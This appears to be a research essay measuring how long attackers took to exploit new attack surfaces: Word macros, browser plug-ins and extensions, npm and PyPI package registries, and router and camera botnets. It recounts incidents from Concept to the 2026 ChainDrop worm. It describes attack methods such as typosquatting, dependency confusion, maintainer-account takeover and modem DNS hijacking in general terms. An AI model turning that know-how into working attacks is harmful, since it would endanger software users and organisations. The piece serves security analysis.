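Word for Windows came out in November 1989 with a macro language called WordBasic. From the first version, Word automatically ran macros with certain reserved names, such as AutoOpen, which ran when someone opened the document, and AutoClose, which ran when someone closed it. Word also kept a default template, NORMAL.DOT, whose macros were available in every document, so a macro that copied itself into this file would stay active after the user closed the original document.

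According to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger were discussing macro viruses before 1990, and Harold Highland devoted a security paper to the subject in 1989. Antivirus specialists were puzzled that such viruses never became common in the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, which had nearly 70% of the spreadsheet market in 1988. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints a history from 1999, has a good explanation. Lotus macros could open and save files only through the program's menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on screen. HyperCard, a Macintosh program for building stacks of linked cards, had a more capable language. It came out in 1987 and had its first virus in 1988.

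The first proof-of-concept macro virus for Word came in December 1994. McNamara described a working virus in *Document Macro Viruses* and put a harmless copy in the paper itself, which was a Word document. Closing the document ran the macro, and dialog boxes showed the reader each step. Word stored macros only in templates, so the macro saved each document as a template but kept its original .DOC name, and Word opened it as usual.

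McNamara asked software makers to add a prompt, switched on by default, before any automatic macro ran. He was surprised that nobody had documented a macro virus before, and thought small outbreaks might have gone unnoticed because virus scanners didn't check documents. His own demonstration virus later escaped, and the table of real infections for 1996 in Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence* lists it with very few reports.

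### Concept

The first macro virus known to have spread widely, Concept, began circulating in July 1995. In September, Sarah Gordon explained in Virus Bulletin (1995) how it worked. When someone opened an infected document, Word ran its AutoOpen macro without prompting the user. The macro checked whether the computer already had the virus. If not, it copied four macros into NORMAL.DOT, one of which replaced the "Save As" command. After that, every document the user saved with this command carried the virus to whoever opened it next, on Windows or on a Mac.

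Concept did almost no damage. It showed a box containing the number 1 and sometimes stopped people from saving their work. A macro named PayLoad, where destructive code could have gone, contained only a remark that this was enough to prove the author's point. Microsoft helped spread the virus by shipping it on a CD-ROM to hundreds of computer makers in August 1995, according to *MS-Word Macro Viruses*. Charles Arthur, a journalist at the Independent, reported industry rumours that a Microsoft contractor had written it, which the company never confirmed. He also recalls in *Following the wrong script* that antivirus programs of the time missed it.

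The Concept macro virus did not appear in Virus Bulletin's table of infections for July 1995. By March 1996 it ranked first, with 91 incidents, or 20.6% of all reports (Virus Bulletin, 1996).

Whether Concept was a major incident depends on how many victims it had. The best evidence is a telephone survey by the National Computer Security Association, a US industry body (NCSA 1997). The NCSA interviewed the people in charge of virus problems at 300 randomly chosen North American workplaces. Each workplace had at least 500 PCs, and together they had 728,798.

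| Period | Share of workplaces with Concept | Reported infections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 1996 | 19% | 11,481 |
| July to December 1996 | 31% | 13,662 |
| January and February 1997 | 34% | 10,750 |

The survey's summary gives a higher figure, 49% of workplaces, but that seems to be a mistake. It equals the 34% that named Concept in early 1997 plus the 15% that reported an unnamed "Word macro" virus.

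Even the lower figures are enough to pass the threshold of 100 organisations. In early 1997, 34% of the sample was already about 102 workplaces. The 19% for the first half of 1996 was only 57, but the sample represented a much larger population. North America certainly had more than about 530 workplaces of this size, so Concept had reached 100 organisations by the middle of 1996.

The other thresholds are less certain. In the first half of 1996, the reported infections amounted to 1.6% of the PCs in the survey. At that rate, Concept would have reached 100,000 devices if comparable workplaces had 6.3 million PCs, which is plausible. But respondents may have counted the same PC twice, and NCSA warns that their estimates may be off by as much as 50%. Outbreaks that infected at least 25 PCs, diskettes or files cost an average of $8,366, so reaching $10 million would have taken about 1,200 of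 them.

### Melissa and what email added

Melissa was a macro virus that sent itself by email. According to CERT (1999), the computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, the first confirmed reports came on Friday 26 March 1999. By Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. CERT had first-hand reports from more than 300 organisations, one of which received 32,000 copies of the message within 45 minutes. Some organisations had to shut down their mail systems.

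Later figures are higher. David Smith, who wrote the virus, pleaded guilty that December, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999) gives a total of more than one million PCs. According to Associated Press' *‘Melissa’ Virus Creator Sentenced to Prison* (2002), Smith and the prosecutors agreed that the virus caused more than $80 million in damage. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* includes an estimate that Melissa infected over 20% of all computers. That can't be right if the Justice Department's figure is even roughly correct, because the world would then have had only about five million computers.

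Melissa clearly meets three of the four numerical thresholds and the notice test. The FBI opened an investigation within days, and CNNfn's *E-mail virus spreads* (1999) reported overloaded servers at companies including Microsoft and Intel. Concept got some press in 1995, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, but much less attention than Melissa.

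Concept and Melissa used the same attack surface. In its advisory on Melissa, CERT (1999) noted that the virus was not known to exploit any new vulnerability. The two differed in how they spread. Concept spread only when someone saved a document and passed it on. Melissa used Microsoft's email program, Outlook, to send itself to fifty people from the victim's address book, in a message that seemed to come from somebody they knew.

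Suppose one recipient in ten opened the attachment and let the macro run. Each infected computer would then infect five more, and a single case would grow to over 100,000 after eight rounds. If each round took eight hours, this would take less than three days.

Email became the main route for spreading macro viruses before anyone automated the process. In NCSA's 1997 survey, 36% of respondents whose latest infection was a macro virus said it came by email. For viruses that hide in the startup area of a disk, the figure was 2%. In a similar survey in 1991, email was not among the reported sources.

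Stanford University (2000) reports that virus infections rose from 32 per 1,000 PCs a month in early 1998 to 80 in early 1999, and attributes the rise to Melissa and an earlier email virus, Happy99. But these rates cover only January and February, before Melissa appeared, so it can't have contributed.

### The lag for macros

Widespread adoption of Word for Windows has to be estimated from sales. Rebello (1993), in *The Glitch at Wordperfect*, cites figures from the research firm Dataquest that put Microsoft at 46% of the word-processing market in 1992 and WordPerfect at 32%, although WordPerfect disputed them. Word had 53% of the market for Windows word processors. Low End Mac's *The Rise of the Microsoft Monopoly* (2008), which uses data from the economist Stan Liebowitz, reports that Word's share was very small at first but grew to more than half of all PC word-processor sales by 1994.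 People keep old programs for years, so use lags behind sales. A reasonable estimate is that 10% of people with a word processor had Word for Windows in 1991, give or take a year.

| Clock starts at | Concept in the wild (1995) | Concept passes the thresholds (1996) | Melissa (1999) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release and Highland's warning (1989) | 6 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Widespread adoption (about 1991) | 4 years | 5 years | 8 years |
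| McNamara's proof of concept (1994) | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |

Concept is the first major incident by the numerical thresholds, with a lag of about five years. The notice test points to Melissa instead, with a lag of eight years. Word probably reached 1% adoption in about 1990 and 25% in about 1993. Measured from those dates, the lag to Concept would be six years and three years.

Concept should count as the first major macro virus incident, because the definition is based on the number of victims and doesn't require serious harm. Changing the definition after seeing the result would make the lag depend on which virus is better known. Melissa's date is a reasonable alternative, because Concept spread over many months and hardly anyone would call it an attack.

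The effort of writing an attack can't explain the wait. Earlier virus writers mostly worked in assembly language, which is difficult, while WordBasic reads almost like English. Gordon wrote that the techniques were so simple that "any idiot" could use them. Under the work-averse model, an attack this easy should have come early.

Perhaps virus writers hadn't thought of using macros. McNamara believed that ordinary users had hardly heard of automatic macros. But an editorial in the same issue as Gordon's article argued that virus writers had known the theory for about as long as researchers had. They lacked an example to copy. Concept provided one in plain text that anyone could read and alter. By 1998 there were over 1,000 variants for Word and other products, according to figures that CERT cites.

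The growth of email probably better explains the three years between Concept and Melissa. Arthur similarly says that Excel macro viruses did not catch on partly because people exchange spreadsheets less often than documents. A lag measured from the adoption of macros may therefore partly reflect how long offices took to adopt email attachments.

### How macro attacks declined

In Office 97, two years before Melissa, Microsoft added the warning that McNamara had asked for. It didn't stop Melissa, because users could switch it off or click through it. The warning showed that a document contained a macro but, as Arthur points out, not what the macro would do. Office XP, released in 2001, added digital signatures, so a company could allow only macros from people it trusted.

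Trend Micro describes a quiet period for macro viruses from 2000 to 2005, then a brief return in 2006, with about 22,000 detections that September. From 2014, criminals used macros on a large scale to install programs that steal bank logins. The macros no longer had to copy themselves, because criminals could send documents containing them in bulk and persuade readers to click "enable".

Microsoft finally made a large difference in 2022, 27 years after Concept, when it began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. It announced the change in February, paused the rollout in the summer and resumed it in late July. The security company Proofpoint found in its data that attackers' use of macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, so many attackers had switched to other file types before the block fully took effect.

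### Programs inside web pages

Browsers began running untrusted programs from websites in 1996. Netscape Navigator 2.0 could run Java applets, small programs delivered through web pages. Internet Explorer 3.0 added support for ActiveX controls that August, and Flash, which played animations and later video, followed around the end of the year.

Java confined applets to a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep them away from the user's files. An ActiveX control had the same powers as any other Windows program, and users had to decide whether to trust the company that had signed it. A flaw in Java could therefore let an applet out of the sandbox, while a malicious ActiveX control needed only the user's consent to do harm.

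Most people on the web in 1996 used Netscape and updated it often, so Java reached more than 10% of web users within the year. ActiveX probably did so in 1997 and Flash by about 1998. Adoption was so fast that using a cut-off of 1% or 25% instead would change these dates by only about a year.

Proofs of concept also came quickly. In 1996 Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach at Princeton found several flaws in Java, including one that let an applet run any code it liked on the visitor's computer. The same year, the programmer Fred McLain published an ActiveX control that shut down the computers of people who visited his page. In January 1997 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, showed on television how an ActiveX control could add a bank transfer to the payments waiting in the finance program Quicken. For plug-ins, release, first proof of concept and widespread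 adoption all fall in about 1996, so the choice of starting date barely changes the measured delay before the first major incident.

Exploitation in the wild began no later than 1999, when a worm called Kak spread through Outlook Express by misusing an ActiveX control that Microsoft had wrongly marked as safe for scripts. Viewing an infected email was enough to infect a computer. In 2003 criminals began to use a flaw in Microsoft's version of Java to install advertising software on the computers of people who visited their websites.

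These website attacks are known as drive-by downloads, because visiting a page is enough to install malicious software. From 2006, criminals could buy exploit kits that automated the attacks. A buyer hijacked ordinary websites, or bought advertising space on them, and added a hidden link to the kit's server. The server checked each visitor's browser and plug-ins, chose an exploit for an outdated one, and installed whatever software the buyer wanted. Buyers did not need to understand the flaws, and the kit's author could add new exploits for all buyers at once.

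### Which plug-in incident was the first major one

Victims are hard to count because drive-by downloads consist of many small infections on many sites. Four events from 2004 onward are the main candidates for the first major incident.

| Event | Plug-in involved | Known size | Years from 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download.Ject, June 2004 | An ActiveX component | Number of victims unknown | 8 |
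| MySpace advertisement, July 2006 | None | About 1 million PCs | 10 |
| MPack attacks, June 2007 | ActiveX controls and QuickTime | More than 10,000 hijacked websites | 11 |
| Flashback, April 2012 | Java | About 700,000 Macs | 16 |

In the Download.Ject attack, criminals broke into web servers running Microsoft software and used them to send a password-stealing program to visitors who used Internet Explorer. The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, issued an alert, so the attack arguably passes the notice test. It can't meet the numerical thresholds without a count of victims.

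The MySpace advertisement is the first of the four with a large count, but it doesn't belong to this attack surface. It installed advertising software through a flaw in how Windows handled a type of image, and would have worked in a browser without plug-ins.

MPack was an exploit kit that Russian criminals sold. In June 2007 its users hijacked more than 10,000 websites, most of them Italian, and the kit attacked visitors through several plug-ins. The attack passes the threshold of 100 organisations if the website owners count as victims. The number of infected visitors is uncertain but probably large, since drive-by downloads were common by then. Niels Provos and colleagues at Google searched for them from January to October 2007 and found over three million malicious web addresses on more than 180,000 sites.

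The Mac malware Flashback is the clearest case. It first spread as a fake Flash installer, then through flaws in Java that required no action from the user. Oracle, which owned Java, fixed the most damaging flaw for Windows in February 2012, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and didn't release the fix until early April. This left Macs exposed to a publicly known flaw for about seven weeks.

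The MPack attacks are the best choice for the first major incident, which gives a lag of about 11 years. This estimate is much less certain than the one for macros. Choosing Flashback instead would make the lag 16 years, and choosing Download.Ject would make it eight. The lag could be as short as four years, because Kak was among the most frequently reported viruses of 2000 and may well have reached 100,000 computers. Kak can be left out only if an ActiveX control misused by an email doesn't count as a browser plug-in.

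Attackers had easier options during most of this time. Until about 2004 they could reach huge numbers of Windows computers with email viruses like Melissa, or with worms that needed no action by the user. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default and made such worms less effective. Charging advertisers and other criminals for each installation on an infected home computer also became common only in the early 2000s. This timing fits the theory that attackers keep using old methods while those still work, but it is weak evidence for any one cause because several things changed at once.

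Java became a common target long after criminals had learned to attack browsers. Microsoft reported about six million attempted attacks on Java in the third quarter of 2010, far more than a year earlier. Java ran on most PCs by then, but many owners didn't know they had it and never updated it. Blackhole, an exploit kit that appeared in 2010 and cost about $1,500 a year, relied heavily on Java flaws.

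### How plug-ins disappeared

Vendors first changed the defaults. Service Pack 2 stopped web pages from asking users to install ActiveX controls as soon as a page opened, and showed a less prominent bar instead. After Flashback, Apple removed its Java plug-in from Mac browsers in October 2012. In January 2013 criminals began exploiting another Java flaw before Oracle had a fix, and the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Browser makers then began requiring a click before a plug-in would run.

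Removal took longer because many companies and websites depended on plug-ins. Google's Chrome dropped support for Java and most other plug-ins in September 2015, and Firefox did so in March 2017. Adobe ended support for Flash on 31 December 2020. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, the last major browser with ActiveX, in June 2022. By then web pages could play video and animation without plug-ins, so users lost little. Exploit kits had already declined after Russian police arrested the author of Blackhole in 2013 and the group behind Angler, another leading kit, in 2016.

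### Browser extensions

Extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, for example to block advertisements or store passwords. They form a separate attack surface because an attacker can use them without finding a flaw. Many extensions have permission to read and change every page the user visits, and browsers install new versions automatically. Someone who takes over a developer's account or buys a popular extension can therefore send malicious code to all its users within hours.

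Firefox supported extensions from its first full release in 2004, and Chrome added them in January 2010. Widespread adoption probably came between 2008 and 2010, but this is a rough estimate because figures for the share of all browser users with an extension are scarce.

The date of the first major incident involving Chrome extensions depends on whether deceptive advertising counts. In 2015 Google disabled 192 extensions that had deceptively inserted advertisements into web pages, affecting 14 million users. The makers of these extensions were themselves dishonest, and many users saw nothing worse than extra advertisements. In the summer of 2017 attackers used phishing emails to take over the accounts of the developers of at least eight extensions, including Web Developer, which had about a million users. Measured from 2010, the lag is five years if the 2015 case counts and seven if it does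 not.

The same method worked again on 24 December 2024 against Cyberhaven, which sells software to prevent data theft. An employee received an email that appeared to come from Google's extension store and threatened to remove the company's extension. By following a link in the email, the employee gave the attackers' application permission to publish new versions of the extension. The malicious version was available for about a day and could reach some 400,000 users. It collected login data, mainly for Facebook advertising accounts. Investigators then found that the same campaign had affected more than 30 extensions with about 2.6 million users in total.

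Larger cases have followed. In December 2025 the security company Koi described a group whose extensions for Chrome and Edge had 4.3 million users. Some had behaved normally for years before an update made them malicious. That month, attackers also published a tampered version of the extension for Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, and stole about $8.5 million. Losses of $10 million would have been enough on their own to make the theft a major incident.

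Browser makers removed plug-ins but kept extensions. Chrome's newer rules forbid extensions from downloading code from elsewhere after installation, which makes malicious code easier to find during review. However, an attacker who gains access to a developer's account can still put malicious code in an update.

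## Malicious software in package registries

Package registries, like browser extensions, let an attacker reach many users through one developer's account. A package is a piece of reusable code for a task such as reading dates or drawing charts. A registry is a public website where anyone can publish packages, usually without prior review. The largest are npm, for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index (PyPI). Programmers relied on registries for years before the first large attack, though its date depends heavily on how one counts victims.

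### How one command can run code from hundreds of strangers

A programmer adds a package to a project by typing a short command, such as "npm install" followed by the package's name. The package manager, which carries out the command, downloads the package, the packages it depends on, and the packages those depend on. Markus Zimmermann and colleagues calculated in 2019 that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers (the people who publish them). Many applications use dozens of packages directly, so one command can bring in code from hundreds of people. The programmer may not know that an application contains a particular package, as many companies found with Log4j.

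Edge (2016) explains in *Typosquatting in package repositories* that Python's package manager runs a file from the package during installation, and that the npm and Ruby package managers also let packages run code at that point. This code has the same permissions as the user who runs the command. On a programmer's computer, it can often read passwords for cloud services and the tokens used to publish packages.

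Package managers can install updates without anyone choosing them. If a project specifies version "^3.3.5" of an npm package, npm accepts any later version below 4.0.0, so the project's next fresh installation would include a malicious version 3.3.6. Programmers can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact versions to use until someone updates it.

Attackers have four main ways to get their code installed. They can publish a package under a lookalike name, such as "reqeusts" for the popular "requests", and wait for typing errors. The wrong name can also come from a faulty tutorial or a language model that made it up, according to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025). They can steal a maintainer's account and publish a new version of a package that people already trust. They can offer to take over a project from a volunteer who has lost interest in it. Finally, they can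 publish a public package with the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number, which some package managers will install instead of the private one. In February 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan reported using this method to run harmless code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

### When registries came into wide use

PyPI opened in 2003, but installing packages from it became easy only gradually, and pip, today's standard tool, came out in 2008. npm appeared in 2010 and has been included since 2011 with Node.js, the main system for running JavaScript outside a browser.

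Download figures from the early years are scarce, but npm recorded roughly 100 million downloads a month in late 2013. Half a million programmers downloading 200 packages each a month would produce that number, and half a million was probably about a tenth of all JavaScript programmers at the time. npm therefore probably reached widespread adoption around 2013, give or take two years. PyPI probably did so around 2008, though that date is even more uncertain.

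Both registries kept growing. By early 2020, npm had 997,561 packages and PyPI had 186,785, according to *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020). PyPI has since grown to nearly 640,000 packages, according to *CHASE* (2026).

### From lookalike names to stolen accounts

The security researcher Elias Levy predicted attacks through software dependencies in 2003. The earliest malicious package in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm et al., 2020) dates from November 2015, so actual attacks began about two years after npm became widely used.

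The best-known proof of concept came soon afterwards, when Nikolai Tschacher, a German student, uploaded about 200 packages with lookalike names to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry RubyGems for his thesis. Each package reported its installation to his server and warned the user about the mistake. In about two months he received reports from more than 17,000 internet addresses (15,221 for PyPI, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm, according to Edge). In 43% of cases, the code ran with administrator rights. These reports are better evidence than a download count because the code had to run to send them. They also show that a student could reach thousands of computers in 2016 without stolen passwords or a software flaw.

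Criminals used the same method with less success in 2017. According to Ohm and colleagues, someone published 36 related packages on npm, 11 of them within 15 minutes on 19 July and 25 within half an hour on 1 August. One of them, crossenv, imitated the popular cross-env and sent the user's passwords and tokens to the attacker. npm removed the packages after about two weeks. npm counted around 700 downloads of crossenv, mostly by automated systems, and estimated that at most 50 people had installed it.

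In July 2018 an attacker logged into the account of a maintainer who had reused a password, and published a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a widely used tool for checking JavaScript. It stole npm publishing tokens and stayed online for about two hours. npm estimated that the attacker could have obtained the tokens of around 4,500 accounts, and cancelled all tokens issued before the attack. It found no evidence that anyone had used a stolen token.

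The event-stream attack later that year took more patience. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a stranger offered to help maintain the package, which had at least 1.5 million downloads a week. The stranger made several harmless improvements, then added a dependency called flatmap-stream on 9 September. Malicious code appeared in that dependency on 5 October. On 29 October a developer reported an odd warning, which appeared because the malicious code used an outdated function. On 20 November another user suspected an attack, and npm removed the package six days later.

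According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the malicious code worked only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, so it did nothing on almost all the computers it reached. It was designed to steal from accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Several versions of Copay shipped to customers with the code included. A hundred bitcoin was worth about $400,000 at the time, so around 25 thefts of that size would have passed the $10 million threshold for a major incident, but nobody has published a total for the amount stolen.

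On 22 October 2021 an attacker hijacked the account used to publish ua-parser-js, a package that websites use to identify a visitor's browser. Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021) reports that the package had nearly 8 million weekly downloads and that three malicious versions were available for about four hours. These versions mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers and stole passwords. A sudden flood of spam, probably meant to hide npm's notification emails, alerted the maintainer, according to CNCF's *Compromise of NPM package ua-parser-js*. CISA issued an alert the same day. The number of victims is unknown, according to CrowdStrike's *Compromised NPM Package Used in Supply Chain Attack*, and no figure for losses is public.

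### Worms that publish themselves

In September 2025 attackers automated the theft of accounts with a worm called Shai-Hulud, which searched each infected computer for passwords and tokens and posted them publicly on GitHub. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the other packages that the token allowed it to publish. Researchers noticed the worm within about a day, but it reached more than 500 packages. Macro viruses had gone through a roughly similar change when Melissa used Outlook to spread automatically.

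A second version in November 2025 compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to figures from the security company Datadog cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, it tried to destroy the user's files. The security company Entro traced the stolen data to about 1,200 organisations. Trust Wallet blamed the attack for exposing the key that thieves used to publish the tampered version of its browser extension.

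Registry attacks then became common. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used a stolen account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular package for fetching data over the internet. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 npm packages in April and May. The group behind it later published the worm's code, so imitators no longer needed to write their own. Attackers also published a tampered version of Cline, an AI coding agent, in 2026.

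The ChainDrop worm, the largest of these attacks by downloads, began spreading on 4 August 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package with about 127 million weekly downloads. The worm published more than 2,200 malicious versions of over 400 packages within about four hours. The affected packages together had two billion installations a month, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher package count. Security companies published warnings on the day of the attack.

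ChainDrop's confirmed harm is much smaller than its reach. Muncaster names five companies whose packages the worm compromised, including Deliveroo and Qlik, and DoNews' *Keyv维护者GitHub账号遭入侵，恶意蠕虫污染444个npm包* puts the number of affected organisations at more than 14. No total for losses has appeared. Even so, *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), from Sweden's computer emergency team CERT-SE, advised organisations not to install or update npm packages until the maintainers had confirmed that their releases were clean.

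Smaller attacks continued in the autumn. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September researchers found an old Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases. On 8 October a related worm got into Tensorlake, a package with about 12,000 weekly downloads that is used to run AI agents. Researchers detected it within minutes.

### How long malicious packages stay available

Ohm and colleagues found 469 malicious packages from advisories and blogs and obtained the code of 174. These stayed available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, with a median of 67 days and a maximum of 1,216. Of these packages, 61% had lookalike names, typically with one character changed, and 56% ran their malicious code during installation.

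These times are probably too long to be typical. Registries delete malicious packages, so Ohm and colleagues often had to rely on copies from mirrors (sites that duplicate a registry). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who assembled a list of 23,425 malicious packages, point out in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* that a mirror may never copy a package that disappears quickly. A collection built from surviving copies therefore contains too large a share of long-lived packages.

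A newer census, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), covers attacks on established packages, using all npm malware advisories in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026. The advisories include 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 existing packages, from only 33 incidents, because a single worm can hit hundreds of packages. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. The malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours.

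Thousands of people notice when a popular package misbehaves, while a fake package with few users can go unnoticed for years. We therefore can't conclude that detection has improved from months to hours. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that eight malicious npm packages from a campaign called MALFEX came to light only in October 2026, although the first had appeared in August 2023.

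When malicious releases are detected quickly, users can avoid them by waiting before they install new versions. Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks. However, mirrors may keep copies of malicious packages after the registry removes them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors.

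### Why downloads overstate the number of victims

News reports usually measure a registry attack by the weekly downloads of the packages involved, which can be thousands of times the number of victims. Automated systems download packages every time they build or test a program, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. The package semver has about a billion downloads a week, many times the number of programmers in the world.

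Mirrors and security scanners also download packages that nobody uses. *SpellBound* (2020) estimates that a package with fewer than 350 weekly downloads may have no real users. The 219 malicious PyPI packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* had 39,420 downloads in three months, or about 14 per package per week. *CHASE* describes a package that stole Amazon cloud passwords and had 37,100 downloads between March 2021 and November 2024, or about 190 a week. Both averages are below *SpellBound*'s threshold. Some of these downloads may have led to thefts, but the totals can't show how many.

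Large numbers can also come from counting the wrong downloads. In Zhou and colleagues' data, most malicious releases had at most one download, while a few had millions, which were the normal downloads of popular packages with one malicious version. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times* counts downloads over two and a half months, but the malicious code was absent for the first third of that time, according to the dates Arvanitis and colleagues give.

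In the clearest example, on 8 September 2025, a week before Shai-Hulud, attackers used a phishing email to take over the account behind chalk, debug and other packages with more than two billion weekly downloads in total. The malicious versions, which redirected cryptocurrency payments, were online for about two hours. Investigators traced roughly $1,000 in thefts. But companies also spent time checking their systems and replacing passwords, and nobody has added up those costs, so documented losses understate the harm.

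### Which registry attack was the first major one

The answer depends on what counts as a victim. The lags in this table start from npm's widespread adoption in about 2013.

| Event | It is the first major incident if | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eslint-scope, July 2018 | Tokens that the attacker could have stolen count | 5 years |
| event-stream, October 2018 | Computers on which the code did nothing count | 5 years |
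| ua-parser-js, October 2021 | An estimate of affected organisations is enough | 8 years |
| Shai-Hulud's second version, November 2025 | Only a published count of victims is enough | 12 years |

The ua-parser-js hijack is the best choice for the first major incident. The package had 8 million downloads a week, or about 190,000 in the four hours the hijack lasted. If only 1% of those downloads fetched a malicious version, and each affected organisation accounted for ten of them, the attack would still have hit 190 organisations, which is above the threshold of 100. It probably did not reach 100,000 devices, because more than half of the downloads would have had to put a malicious version on a different computer. Concept also qualifies on the basis of an estimate, so counting the hijack is consistent. The hijack arguably passes the notice test too, because CISA issued an alert about it, although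 the agency issues many such alerts.

The eslint-scope attack is a weaker candidate because npm found no sign that anyone had used the login tokens it targeted. NotPetya, a destructive program that caused billions of dollars in damage in 2017, came through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program rather than through a package registry.

The lag also depends on the starting date. If npm reached 1% adoption in 2011 and 25% in 2015, the lag to the ua-parser-js incident is ten years from the first date and six from the second. Treating npm and PyPI as one attack surface would move the starting date to about 2008 and make the lag 13 years. Using npm alone may understate how long attackers took, because the first major incident happened on npm.

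The eight-year wait was more likely due to a lack of profit than a lack of skill, since Tschacher had shown after three years that the attack was easy. A stolen password is worth little until someone finds a use for it, whereas a thief can spend stolen cryptocurrency or mine new coins on other people's computers, as the attackers in the event-stream and ua-parser-js cases tried to do. By 2021 access to packages was also for sale. On 5 October, 17 days before the ua-parser-js hijack, someone on a Russian hacking forum offered an npm developer's account for $20,000, according to Rapid7. The advertised package had more than 7 million weekly installations, which fits ua-parser-js, but Rapid7 could not prove the connection.

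## Botnets of internet-connected devices

Home routers and security cameras were easier to hijack than popular software packages, because attackers often needed only the password in the device's manual rather than a maintainer's account. Mirai, the botnet that made such attacks famous, appeared in 2016. By then, criminals in Brazil had taken over millions of modems, so the lag for connected devices depends on which event counts as the first major incident and which devices are included.

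### Why the devices were easy to take over

A router, camera or video recorder is a small computer, usually running Linux, with no screen to warn its owner of an intruder. Many makers gave every unit of a model the same login. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues found 371 passwords in copies of Mirai and linked some of them to 84 devices or makers. Owners could not change the passwords on some devices, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Attack of Things!* (2016), a report on an earlier botnet family.

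Many devices also accepted logins from anywhere on the internet. eWeek's *The First Linux Botnet* reports that early versions of one NetComm modem did so by default, and that some required no login at all. Makers left recorders open so owners could watch their cameras remotely. Internet providers set up accounts on customers' modems for technical support, and criminals learned the passwords.

Few owners installed updates, and makers were slow to release them. Brazil's telecommunications agency had to approve every modem before sale but tested only whether the modem worked, according to Securelist's *The tale of one thousand and one DSL modems*. A hijacked camera usually keeps working while it attacks other people's systems, so its owner has little reason to complain and its maker little reason to pay for better security.

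### When routers and cameras came into wide use

In OECD countries, broadband subscriptions rose from about 5 per 100 people at the end of 2002 to about 10 at the end of 2004. Assuming 2.5 people per household, that is roughly 12% and 25% of households. Many early subscribers connected a single PC through a simple modem that attackers could not log in to. Home routers, including modems with their own login page, therefore probably reached 10% of households around 2004, give or take two years.

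Network cameras were adopted later. The research firm IHS estimated that they made up about a fifth of the 245 million professionally installed surveillance cameras in 2014, so they probably reached 10% around 2011. This date is even rougher, because many older cameras were connected to the internet through a recorder. Computerworld's *Mirai botnet explained* gives a total of 8.4 billion connected devices by 2017, but that total includes too many kinds of product to date the adoption of any one of them.

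### Botnets and hijackings before Mirai

| Name | Date | Known size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydra | 2008 | Unknown |
| psyb0t | 2009 | 80,000 to 100,000 routers and modems |
| Brazilian modem hijacking | 2011 to 2012 | About 4.5 million modems |
| Carna | 2012 | About 420,000 devices |
| BASHLITE | 2014 to 2016 | Over 1 million devices in many botnets |

Hydra was a free program for building botnets out of routers. TrendAI's *Into the Battlefield* links it to psyb0t, which Terry Baume described in a paper dated 11 January 2009 (White, 2009, *PSYB0T*). That March, psyb0t flooded DroneBL, a service that lists abusive internet addresses.

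The evidence on the psyb0t botnet is too weak to count it as a major incident. DroneBL's *Network Bluepill* estimates that it had infected at least 100,000 devices, which would qualify, but also says that its size "cannot be determined". The operator, who shut psyb0t down the same month, gave a figure of 80,000 and denied attacking anyone.

The Brazilian hijacking is a much stronger candidate. In March 2011 someone published a way to read the administrator's password from modems with a certain chip. Criminals ran a script that searched for these modems, logged in and changed the DNS setting, which determines where a modem looks up the addresses of websites. Customers who typed their bank's address then got a fake page that stole their login. Some attackers switched the false setting on for only a few moments a day to avoid suspicion.

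Brazil's computer emergency team put the total at about 4.5 million modems in March 2012, according to Securelist. That equals 29% of the customers of the country's four largest internet providers. The team counted 300,000 modems that were still hijacked that month, so the attack passes the threshold of 100,000 devices even if the larger figure is far too high. The modems weren't a botnet, since they received no commands after the change, but the definition of a major incident doesn't require a botnet.

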